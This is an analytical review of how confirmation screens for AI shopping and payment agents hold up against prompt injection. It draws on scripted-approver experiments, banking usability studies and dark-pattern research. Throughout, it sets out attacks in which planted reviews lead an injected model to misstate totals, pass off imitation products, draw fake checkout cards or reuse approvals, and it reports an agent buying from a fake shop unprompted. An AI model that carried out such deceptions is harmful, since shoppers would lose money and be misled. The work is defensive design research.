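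The result comes largely from emails. In the banking tasks, a careful approver with the short card let through only 1% of the attacks, because the payee and amount are most of what there is to know about a bank transfer. A purchase involves many more details. On a marketplace, orders A and C might show the same payee, with totals only $2.18 apart. European rules on remote payments require the approval code to be tied to the amount and payee that the payer saw, which would catch a switch to order B but doesn't verify which kettle the buyer receives.

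For the approver who trusted the assistant's words, the table shows that the short card did better than the full card with an explanation (18% against 54%), but only because it had no room for the assistant's account.

A card can also mislead if software draws it from text that somebody else chose. The researchers found that the sample card for Google's protocol shows whatever name the merchant wrote, while the payment goes to the merchant's identification number, so two different sellers could look the same on the card. Google's specification asks for a trusted display, and the weakness is in sample code, but a developer who copied that code would make it easy for the seller of order C to pose as another merchant.

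They found a larger gap in elicitation, a feature of the Model Context Protocol that lets a company's server send the user a question. The tested software passed the server's message on unchanged. Two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another, produced identical requests, and both went through after an "accept". Under the protocol's rules, developers are already supposed to handle sensitive requests another way. A ChatGPT app with its own panel doesn't have to use this feature, but the test shows that a confirmation offers little protection when nothing connects its text to the payment.

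### Changes after the approval

Four of the scripted attacks took place after the approver had agreed, for example by swapping the details of the action or using one approval to make an $80 payment twice. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only the assistant's session, and never against the full design. Kodathala and colleagues describe this as expected, since an approval that doesn't name the action can be used for another. Instant Checkout's token fell between these two designs, and its single-use rule would have blocked the second $80 payment.

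The full design sent the card to the user's phone. A card drawn by trusted software on the assistant's own computer did just as well in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted ones. The three differences came from an optional "allow similar" button, not from the phone. This is mildly reassuring for ChatGPT's card, which appeared on the same screen as the chat. But none of the attacks tampered with the computer's display, so the tests didn't show whether using a phone would help against that kind of attack.

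### The browser experiment

Irshad and colleagues ran 293 trials in which an assistant driven by one of five live models worked through small web pages that the team had built, 13 with an attack and 11 without. The harmless tasks included sending a contact form and paying an authorised $20. A server recorded what each page received, so a model couldn't pass a test just by claiming to have finished.

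| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Text taken from the page's button | 72% | 77% |
| Card drawn from the pending action | 0% | 78% |
| The same card, without marking page text as untrusted for the model | 0% | 77% |

The 72% figure is for a confirmation that repeated the button's label, which the page's author writes, so the gap between 72% and 0% is not a gap between a model-written summary and a software-drawn card. The "Save draft" button that makes a money transfer fooled the approver in every trial.

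The experiment is more relevant to dishonest shops than to hijacked models. In many of the attacks, the model did exactly what the user had asked, and the page secretly sent the message or the money somewhere else. At an honest kettle shop with one planted review, the button's label would be truthful, and the false $50.78 would come from the model. Irshad and colleagues tested only the label, though their formal argument also covers text written by the model.

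The two scripted approvers also followed different rules. The approver that saw the label refused if the label contained "delete", "transfer", "wire", "withdraw" or "pay" and the user's request didn't, and otherwise agreed. Given the request "buy me one kettle, under $60 delivered", it would refuse the correct order at a button marked "Pay now" and accept order B at a button marked "Place order".

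The approver that received the card was a script that refused whenever the software had marked the action as an elevated risk, and agreed otherwise. It didn't use the recipient or the amount. The published algorithm doesn't support Irshad and colleagues' statement that the two approvers differ only in the evidence they receive. The 0% therefore mostly measures whether the team's risk rules recognised attacks that the same team had written. One attack tested something else by changing the recipient after approval, and the software blocked it.

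The risk rules suited the harmless tasks well because the user had named the amount, so the rule against unmentioned amounts never blocked a legitimate action. Given only a $60 limit, the software would flag all three kettle orders and the script would refuse them, provided the shop's order form contains the total. If the form contains only a reference to a cart on the shop's server, as many shops' forms probably do, the card would have no amount to show or flag, and order B might go through.

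The paper also has smaller problems. It gives the number of scenarios as 24 in most places but ten in another. Three of the five models ran only part of the tests, in an earlier pilot, and one of them contributed just seven trials. The team calls all five models open, although Google doesn't release Gemini 2.5 Flash openly. A separate run on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had similar results, with attacks falling from 80% to 0%, but it was small.

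The experiment shows that a working browser can read the recipient and the amount from a pending action, display them, and block a late change. It can do this without an extra call to a language model and without preventing the harmless tasks. The experiment is much weaker evidence about what an approver does with the information.

### What a scripted approver can show

A scripted approver is most informative when it fails. If a program that compares every word with the request can't detect a false summary, a person reading the same summary can't either, unless they look somewhere else, such as the shop's page. The 54% figure is therefore fairly persuasive evidence against written descriptions, because even a careful reader can't find information that the summary leaves out.

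When the script succeeds, we learn only that the card contained enough information to expose the attack. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that their careful approver is circular and better than any person, because it compares the card with the one the gateway would have drawn for the correct action.

In shopping there may be no single correct action to compare with. *AutoDojo* (2026) lists the requests in an existing set of shopping tests for AI agents, including a smart watch with no other requirements, headphones as cheap as possible, and a black Adidas T-shirt with a rating above 4.5. Neither team ran its card on these tasks. Almost any smart watch would match the first request, so the approver would have only their own taste to go on. The careful script would refuse order C because it would already know that order A was the right one, which a shopper doesn't know.

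Some results also depend directly on rates the researchers assumed. They set the script that overlooks things to miss a changed name in an email address 20% of the time and a plainly different web host 5% of the time. When the assistant kept asking for approval of different attacks in one session, it eventually succeeded against this script every time. Limiting the number of requests reduced its success rate to between 45% and 60%. Repeated attempts plausibly help the attacker, but these percentages follow from the assumed rates.

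In a simulation of tired approvers, attackers succeeded in 35% of sessions when approvers were asked about every action, and in 31% when they were asked only about amounts and new payees. The ranking of the options changed with the assumed level of fatigue, and the researchers don't treat the results as a finding about people.

### From tool calls to a real checkout

Kodathala and colleagues drew their card from the tool call itself. That works for a bank transfer, where the call contains the recipient and the amount. But a checkout call may contain little more than an item identifier or a session number, so a card drawn only from that call would match it and still be nearly useless to the user. Instant Checkout's card used the merchant's reply instead, which means the user also has to trust the merchant.

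The experiments' evidence against model-written summaries applies well to ChatGPT, because the weakness comes from the model writing the text, and a kettle's price is as easy to misreport as a bank transfer. Their evidence for the card applies to order B, where a wrong figure stands out against a limit. It applies poorly to order C, and neither experiment tested a case quite like it.

Neither experiment appears to have a published replication. Part of the work would be cheap, since Kodathala and colleagues have released their code and data and spent under $10 on their model approvers. A replication would be more useful if it used purchases instead of emails.

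### Tests on shopping agents

Other researchers have tested agents that shop or pay, but they measured different things. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) introduces prompt injection tests that run from product search to checkout and include planted content in reviews and ratings. The user's request gives the agent the permissions it needs in advance, and some requests let it choose a substitute if the reviews recommend one. The tests can show whether a planted review changes the purchase, but comparing confirmation screens would also require someone to approve the purchase.

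In *APort Vault* (2026), researchers scored payment agents by whether the money went to a recipient on an approved list. At one level of the test, the agents asked to make a transfer in 79.4% of 34,972 attempts, but only 25 attempts, about one in 1,400, sent money to anyone off the list. The researchers warn against reading either figure as the rate of successful attacks, because a request can be what the user wanted and a payment to an approved recipient can still result from manipulation. If the kettle shop is on the list, Order B is a manipulated payment of this kind, because it pays an approved shop for the wrong kettle.

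*Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports attacks on a shopping agent that uses Google's protocol. The agent chooses the product before the user approves the cart, so the later signatures don't protect that choice.

The test closest to real life had no confirmation screen to assess. The security company Guardio reports in *Scamlexity* that it sent Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake shop. In some runs, Comet refused or asked the user to finish the checkout manually. In others, it filled in the saved address and card details and bought the watch without asking. Guardio sells protection against scams, so it had a reason to publish the alarming runs, but even one such run shows that an accurate card helps only if the product reliably stops to display it.

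In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), human participants supervised an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The researchers varied which actions participants had to approve but described the actions the same way to everyone, so the study doesn't show whether people would have caught more problems with a better card.

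## Can a shopper still be misled when the card is accurate?

Even if an injected model can't alter a checkout card, it may have picked the product on it, and it writes the chat above it. The card may also lack a detail the shopper needed, or the shopper may press the button without reading the card. The two card experiments used scripts and language models in place of shoppers, so they can't show how often shoppers would be misled. Better evidence comes from bank customers, who have had to check payments on separate displays for nearly twenty years. Researchers have tested how well they do it.

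### When the model has chosen the wrong product

Every line on the card for order C, the imitation kettle, is true, but the model's chat message above it is false: "Here's the kettle you asked for, from a well-reviewed seller." That message didn't come from a merchant's server, and no software checked it.

In the notation of Irshad and colleagues, an attacker who can't change the card can only succeed with an order from this set:

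{ a : θ(a) appears consistent with I }

Many orders can fit a vague request. Any kettle priced up to $50.45 fits "one kettle, under $60 delivered", because $4.54 tax and $5.00 delivery bring the total to $59.99. The limit excludes order B, at $91.11, but a genuine, overpriced kettle at $59.99 delivered still fits and would cost the user $9.21 more than order A. An imitation at that price also fits, and if it doesn't work, the user loses the whole price until they get a refund.

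A request for a specific product from a specific shop would leave the attacker much less choice. But people often ask an assistant for help because they don't know which product they want.

Kodathala and colleagues assume away the same weakness in their formal proof that no action runs without the approver's agreement. The proof holds only if the approver decides from the card's trusted fields and ignores the assistant's explanation. When the researchers removed this assumption, the Tamarin program found a counterexample in which the assistant describes a payment as sending 5 to Alice, but the payment sends 500 to an attacker, and the approver agrees because of the description. The signature on the approval remains valid because it covers the true payment.

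Online banking customers have been misled in a similar way. Many banks show the details of a transfer on a separate device that also produces a one-time code, which the customer should enter only if the details are right. In *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign?*, Haupert and Gabert (2019) asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices, using the type of code they used with their own bank. In the second transfer, the researchers secretly replaced the recipient's account number. They also put the false details on the web page that asked for the code, so the page matched the device and only the invoice showed the right account number. Many participants checked against the web page instead of the invoice, and a majority didn't check at all.

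An injected model could mislead a shopper at checkout by choosing an imitation and giving its true name and price in the chat. The card then shows the same name and price, which looks reassuring but only confirms that the chat and the card refer to the same listing, which the model chose. The bank customers had an invoice to check against, but a shopper who asked for "one kettle" can compare the order only with their own idea of a good kettle.

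No confirmation screen can choose well on the user's behalf, and people also buy bad kettles on the advice of shop assistants and friends. But a model's advice can change because a stranger has left a review containing instructions, which doesn't usually happen with a friend's advice. A platform can reduce the model's influence by having ordinary software draw a list of matching products and letting the user pick. The model might still affect the order of the list, but it could no longer present one listing as the only answer.

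### What the card leaves out

Someone buying a kettle on a marketplace may want to know who is selling it, whether it is new, whether the purchase starts a subscription and whether they can return it. In OpenAI's checkout session specification, a line item has no field for condition, renewal date or return period. Stripe's *Build the Agentic Commerce Protocol checkout endpoints* gives much the same structure.

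The specification gives each delivery option a name, a carrier, and the earliest and latest arrival times. A card that follows it can therefore show that the kettle will arrive on Thursday, but it has no standard place to show that the kettle is second-hand.

Merchants can supply such information in two other ways. They can link to their terms of use, privacy policy and shop policies, where a return rule would normally appear. They can also attach a message for the customer, in plain or formatted text, and tie it to a particular line of the order. A careful shop could write "Refurbished, 90-day returns" beside the kettle, though the specification doesn't require it. Adyen, a payments company, documents a version of the session that also includes discount codes and requests for marketing consent, and it too provides the merchant's policies as links.

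An injected model can mislead the user about details the card leaves out. Suppose the $42.00 kettle is listed as second-hand on its product page, but the model writes in the chat that it is "brand new, with free returns". The card correctly shows the kettle's name and a total of $50.78. Nothing on it contradicts the model's claim, so the user doesn't find out until the parcel arrives.

Instant Checkout gave shoppers some protection against hidden subscriptions. If a seller bundled a kettle with a monthly filter plan, the first charge could match the checkout card exactly. But the payment token worked only once, so the seller couldn't have used it to charge for the second month. A payment card that the user has saved with the merchant, or typed into the merchant's page, has no such limit.

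When users take over payment on the merchant's page, they can see more information but may not use it well. Websites sometimes contain dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they would otherwise avoid, such as a pre-ticked box for a subscription. *SusBench* (2025) measured how often people and AI agents avoided dark patterns planted in web pages. People avoided them 67.5% of the time, and the best agent, Browser Use running OpenAI's GPT-5, avoided them 68.3% of the time. Newer agents may do better, but the result gives little reason to think that a user who takes over will spot a ticked box that the agent missed.

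In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a card that showed only the payee and amount let more attacks through than a full one, but a card that listed every term and condition would bury the total. It might be better to show only the exceptions. A platform could require merchants to declare whether an item is used, renews automatically or can't be returned, and the card could mention these facts only when they apply. This would mean some extra work for merchants, and a dishonest one could lie, but shoppers wouldn't have to rely on the model for this information.

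### Imitation cards and lookalike pages

A chat program usually lets the model format its replies with headings, tables and links. That is enough to make a passable copy of a checkout card:

```
Order summary            Verified by ChatGPT

Steel kettle                          $42.00
Delivery                               $5.00
Tax                                    $3.78
Total                                 $50.78

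Confirm and pay
```

Here the last line would be a link. The model needs no access to the real card to write this.

The copy's effect depends on what counts as approval. If the assistant accepts a typed "yes", as Operator did, the user may approve order B after reading a table that shows $50.78. Instant Checkout required the user to press "Pay" on ChatGPT's own card, so a copy in the chat couldn't have produced a payment token. The user would still have seen the real card, with $91.11 on it, before paying.

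A copy of the checkout card can do harm even without a token. Its link can lead to a page where the attacker collects the user's card number. It can also make the real card look like a tedious second step, so a user who has just read the copy carefully may well press the real card's button without reading again.

Styling alone doesn't prove that the platform drew a card, because anyone can copy a logo, a padlock or a shade of green. It would be evidence only if the model couldn't produce it and the user knew that.

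Kodathala and colleagues tested the Model Context Protocol's feature for asking users questions. Text that imitated trusted labels reached the user's program unchanged, while the tool paid a different account. A 521-character message also got through unchanged, although it included 400 blank characters that could push an important detail off the screen.

Their own card has rules against misleading names and hidden text. Names that the assistant chose appear only in a separate section with a fixed prefix, so a field named "Verified by client" can't pass for one of the card's own labels. The software marks invisible characters, replaces long runs of blanks with a count, and shortens long values until the user expands them. These rules apply only inside the card and don't stop a model from drawing another card elsewhere.

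To protect shoppers from imitation checkout cards, a platform has to reserve things that the model can't use. One is a place on the screen, such as a payment sheet over the chat or the browser's own frame. Another is the ability to take payment. If shoppers can pay only by pressing the platform's own button, and never by typing a reply, an imitation card can do harm only by sending them elsewhere. The platform can also refuse to draw buttons or forms that the model writes.

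Links are harder to restrict because a shopping assistant has to send people to shops. The platform could check each checkout link against the addresses of merchants it already knows and warn about the rest, but small or new shops would then get more warnings than large ones, even if they were honest.

A fingerprint or face check is hard to imitate with text, but Kodathala and colleagues point out that the phone component that signs the approval doesn't display what it is signing.

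Reserving a place on the screen also helps only if people notice when a request appears in the wrong place, and they may not. heise online's *Digital payment transactions* reports a November 2023 survey by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, in which 1,035 internet users judged two genuine and two fraudulent payment scenarios. Only 57% suspected fraud in the fraudulent ones. The survey had asked them to look for fraud, so people who are simply shopping would probably do worse.

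Web addresses and security warnings don't seem to make up for what the card leaves out. In *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking*, a German summary of research on preventing bank fraud, Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch (2017) report that 40% of participants paid attention to whether a connection was encrypted. When a browser questioned a site's security certificate, 76% would have accepted an exception and continued. Encryption also doesn't prove that a shop is genuine, since a fake shop can encrypt its pages too.

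### Do people notice a changed payment?

*An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization* (AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of whether people read a trusted display. Participants played customers of a simulated online bank. For each transfer, the bank texted them the payment details and a code, and they were supposed to check the details before copying the code into the web page. In some transfers, the researchers changed the recipient's account number, as malicious software on the customer's computer might. The text message accurately showed the changed number.

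According to a university press release, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), 21% of the attacks succeeded when the researchers changed five or more digits of the number, and 61% succeeded when they changed only one. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports the same rates. It describes the smaller change as one digit in eight and the larger as half the digits, which doesn't quite match the press release.

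Alhanahnah and Chadwick (2016), in *Boosting usability for Protecting Online Banking Applications Against APTs*, report 92 participants in that study. They ran two experiments of their own with a simulated USB device that displayed each payment for the customer to accept or decline. One version also read the payment aloud.

In the first experiment, ten master's students entered five payments from a printed sheet with each version. The researchers said they were testing how easy the devices were to use, but secretly changed one digit in one account number each time. Seven students missed the change with the silent device, and four missed it with the speaking one. The difference is only three people, and everyone used the silent device first, so practice may explain some of it.

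For the second experiment, the researchers recruited people online and paid them small sums. They considered only 413 of the 2,249 submissions valid. Many of the others had payments entered incorrectly or all five declined. In the valid submissions, 12% of participants noticed the change with the silent device and 33% with the speaking device. The researchers suspected that many participants had accepted everything without looking, but couldn't distinguish them from careful people who had missed a digit.

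| Study | People | What changed | Missed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlZomai and colleagues | 92 | At least about half the account number | 21% of attacks |
| AlZomai and colleagues | 92 | One digit | 61% of attacks |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, students, silent device | 10 | One digit | 70% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, students, speaking device | 10 | One digit | 40% |
| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, online, silent device | 192 | One or more digits | 88% |
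| Alhanahnah and Chadwick, online, speaking device | 221 | One or more digits | 67% |

The people who rushed through the online experiment are relevant to a checkout designer because shoppers rush too, although they make it harder for a bank to learn how well careful people can check a number. However, the online participants had nothing to lose if a payment went to the wrong account, so they had more reason to rush than shoppers do.

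Kettle orders should be easier to check than account numbers in one way, because most people can see that $91.11 is more than $60, while an account number is a meaningless string. Order B is closest to the larger change, and perhaps easier to notice. Order C is harder to notice than even the one-digit change, because the shopper has no invoice to check it against.

The earlier illustration assumed that 2% of attacks took over the model and that users refused nine in ten bad orders. If users instead missed 21% of the bad orders, 0.42% of attacks would end in a purchase. If they missed 61%, 1.22% would, which is only a modest improvement on 2%.

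The participants may also have been more or less careful than real shoppers. People may take more care with their own money than with a simulated bank's. But the researchers attacked a large share of the payments, while a real shopper might make hundreds of genuine purchases before encountering a false one, and few people keep reading a screen carefully when it has always been right.

Research on warnings finds that people respond to an interruption if it is unusual enough. Alhanahnah and Chadwick cite a large field study by Akhawe and Felt in which most users stopped at browser warnings. A tenth clicked through Firefox's warnings about malicious sites, a quarter clicked through Chrome's, and a third clicked through Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. Haupert and Gabert cite a 2015 brain-imaging study in which warnings that changed their appearance each time reduced habituation,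 the weakening of attention to something familiar. A checkout card that looks the same for every purchase lacks this variation.

That suggests a platform shouldn't expect shoppers to notice a problem just because an ordinary card shows the correct information. Something else probably has to draw their attention to it.

### People who supervise agents

Studies of people working with AI agents suggest something similar, though none appears to have shown real shoppers a false chat message alongside an accurate checkout card.

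Some users are careful with agents that operate websites as a person would. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), users described watching an agent's steps closely and insisting on confirmation before sensitive ones. Some avoided giving it sensitive business documents.

Watching the agent can help shoppers avoid being misled. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people supervised an agent on pages containing dark patterns. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising. But they focused on the path the agent had chosen and paid less attention to the rest of the page. They also had to divide their attention between the agent's actions and its written plan, which appeared side by side, as in Operator.

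Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One of them said, "I assume (it's) the cheapest one...correct?" Order C depends on much the same mistake. The user sees a plausible product, thinks of a good reason for the choice, and doesn't check whether the reason is true. Another participant wanted the agent to highlight the important terms instead of displaying a long account of its thinking.

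People may also not realize they are supervising badly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced work with hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the defects. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it. Programming is harder to check than a kettle order, so the rate of mistakes probably doesn't carry over to shopping. But shoppers may be similarly confident, because seeing a genuine card gives them some reason to feel safe.

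### What a platform can change, and at what cost

The card could simply show the user's own request beside the order, in a line such as "You asked for: one kettle, under $60 delivered." The platform already stores the user's messages, so software can copy the words exactly. If the model summarised the request instead, a prompt injection could make it change the limit to $100, so that order B looked acceptable.

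The request also has to fit on the card. In a long conversation, the user may mention the price limit in one message, the colour in another, and change their mind in a third. Software would have to decide which messages to show, and the result could be too long to read. Even a perfect copy of the request wouldn't expose order C, because that order is a kettle under $60.

Software could go further and mark the differences. AlZomai's team proposed this for banking because comparing long numbers by eye is tedious. The customer photographs the payment on the computer screen, and a phone app reads the picture and compares it with the details the bank received. In a test with 12 people, the phone read the payment correctly in 49 of 60 attempts, or about 82%. A chat platform would avoid these errors because it wouldn't have to read a picture.

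The difficulty for shopping is turning a request into something software can compare. "Under $60 delivered" has to become a maximum of 6000 cents. A model could do that, but it should do so before reading any product pages, so that planted text can't influence the number. The software would then store the number where the model couldn't change it. Alternatively, the user could type the limit into a form. Either way, order B would trigger a clear warning, or the platform could block it until the user raised the limit.

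Each extra check also causes false alarms. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway can flag a payment to a recipient the user has never paid before, which is a sensible rule for bank transfers. But shoppers regularly buy from new sellers, so a similar warning on a checkout card would appear so often that people would learn to ignore it. Warnings are probably best kept for things the user stated outright, such as a price limit, a quantity or a named shop.

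Keeping the model's text off the confirmation screen helps protect approvers who trust the assistant. Removing the assistant's explanation cut successful attacks on them from 54% to 5%. Haupert and Gabert found a comparable arrangement at Sparkasse Nürnberg, a German savings bank, in April 2019. Its confirmation page showed full transfer details to customers who received codes by text message or app, but none to customers who used one type of code device. The device users had no false page to compare the device with, so they had more reason to look at the invoice.

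The model's text can still be useful. It might mention that the cheaper kettle has no automatic shut-off, which a card built from the merchant's data may omit. As a compromise, Kodathala and colleagues keep the assistant's explanation collapsed until the approver opens it.

The most reliable remedy in the banking literature, and the least convenient, is to have customers retype some of the payment details. Sm@rt TAN-plus, a handheld device used with many German bank accounts, calculates the code from what they type. If malicious software has changed the payment, the code doesn't match and the bank cancels the payment, even if the customer notices nothing. A typing mistake also cancels the payment, which is annoying but safe. Alhanahnah and Chadwick, whose own speaking device was easier to use, still concluded that German banks had made a good choice.

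A shopping assistant could similarly ask users to type the total they expect before it shows the card. Someone who believed the model's $50.78 would type that, and the platform would stop order B because its actual total is $91.11. Order C would still go through if the model had given its true price. Most people would find the extra typing tiresome for a kettle, but they might accept it for a purchase of several hundred dollars.

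Reading the order aloud is less demanding, and the banking experiments suggest that it helps somewhat. It would be awkward on a train.

Platforms may prefer to ask for approval less often. Kodathala and colleagues' card offered an "allow similar" option, which lets the assistant repeat an approved type of action within limits. They tested it, using scripts in place of people, against an attack that tried to reuse a permission for a different recipient. When the script read the main fields but sometimes missed differences, the option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to 0%. When the script approved without reading 30% of the time, the option raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions. These rates depend on the researchers' assumptions about carelessness, but a person's careless approval would also cover later actions.

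### Which falsehoods survive in each arrangement

The table covers cases where a prompt injection has taken over the model and the user reads the final screen. The merchant is honest in all of them except those where the user reaches a fake shop.

| What the injected model does | Model-written summary | Platform-drawn card | App-drawn checkout | Hand-over to the merchant's page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
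| Gives a false total for order B | Works | Fails if the total comes from the merchant's session | Works if the app copies the model's total | Fails at a genuine shop |
| Hides an extra item | Works | Fails if the card lists every item in the session | Works if the app copies the model's list | Fails if the shop lists the items at checkout |
| Presents order C as the kettle the user wanted | Works | Works, through the chat | Works, through the chat and perhaps the panel | Works, through the chat |
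| Describes a second-hand kettle as new | Works | Works unless the merchant's name for the item or a message gives its condition | Depends on what the app shows | Harder, because the user can open the product page |
| Draws an imitation confirmation | Unnecessary, because the model writes the real one | Can mislead, but can't issue a payment token | Can mislead, but can't press the app's button | Can lead to a fake shop that takes the card number |
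| Changes the order after the user agrees | Works | The token limits the total and the merchant | Depends on the payment method | Works if the user returns control before placing the order |
| Skips the confirmation | Works | No documented way | Depends on the app | Works if the shop has a saved card and the model can place the order |
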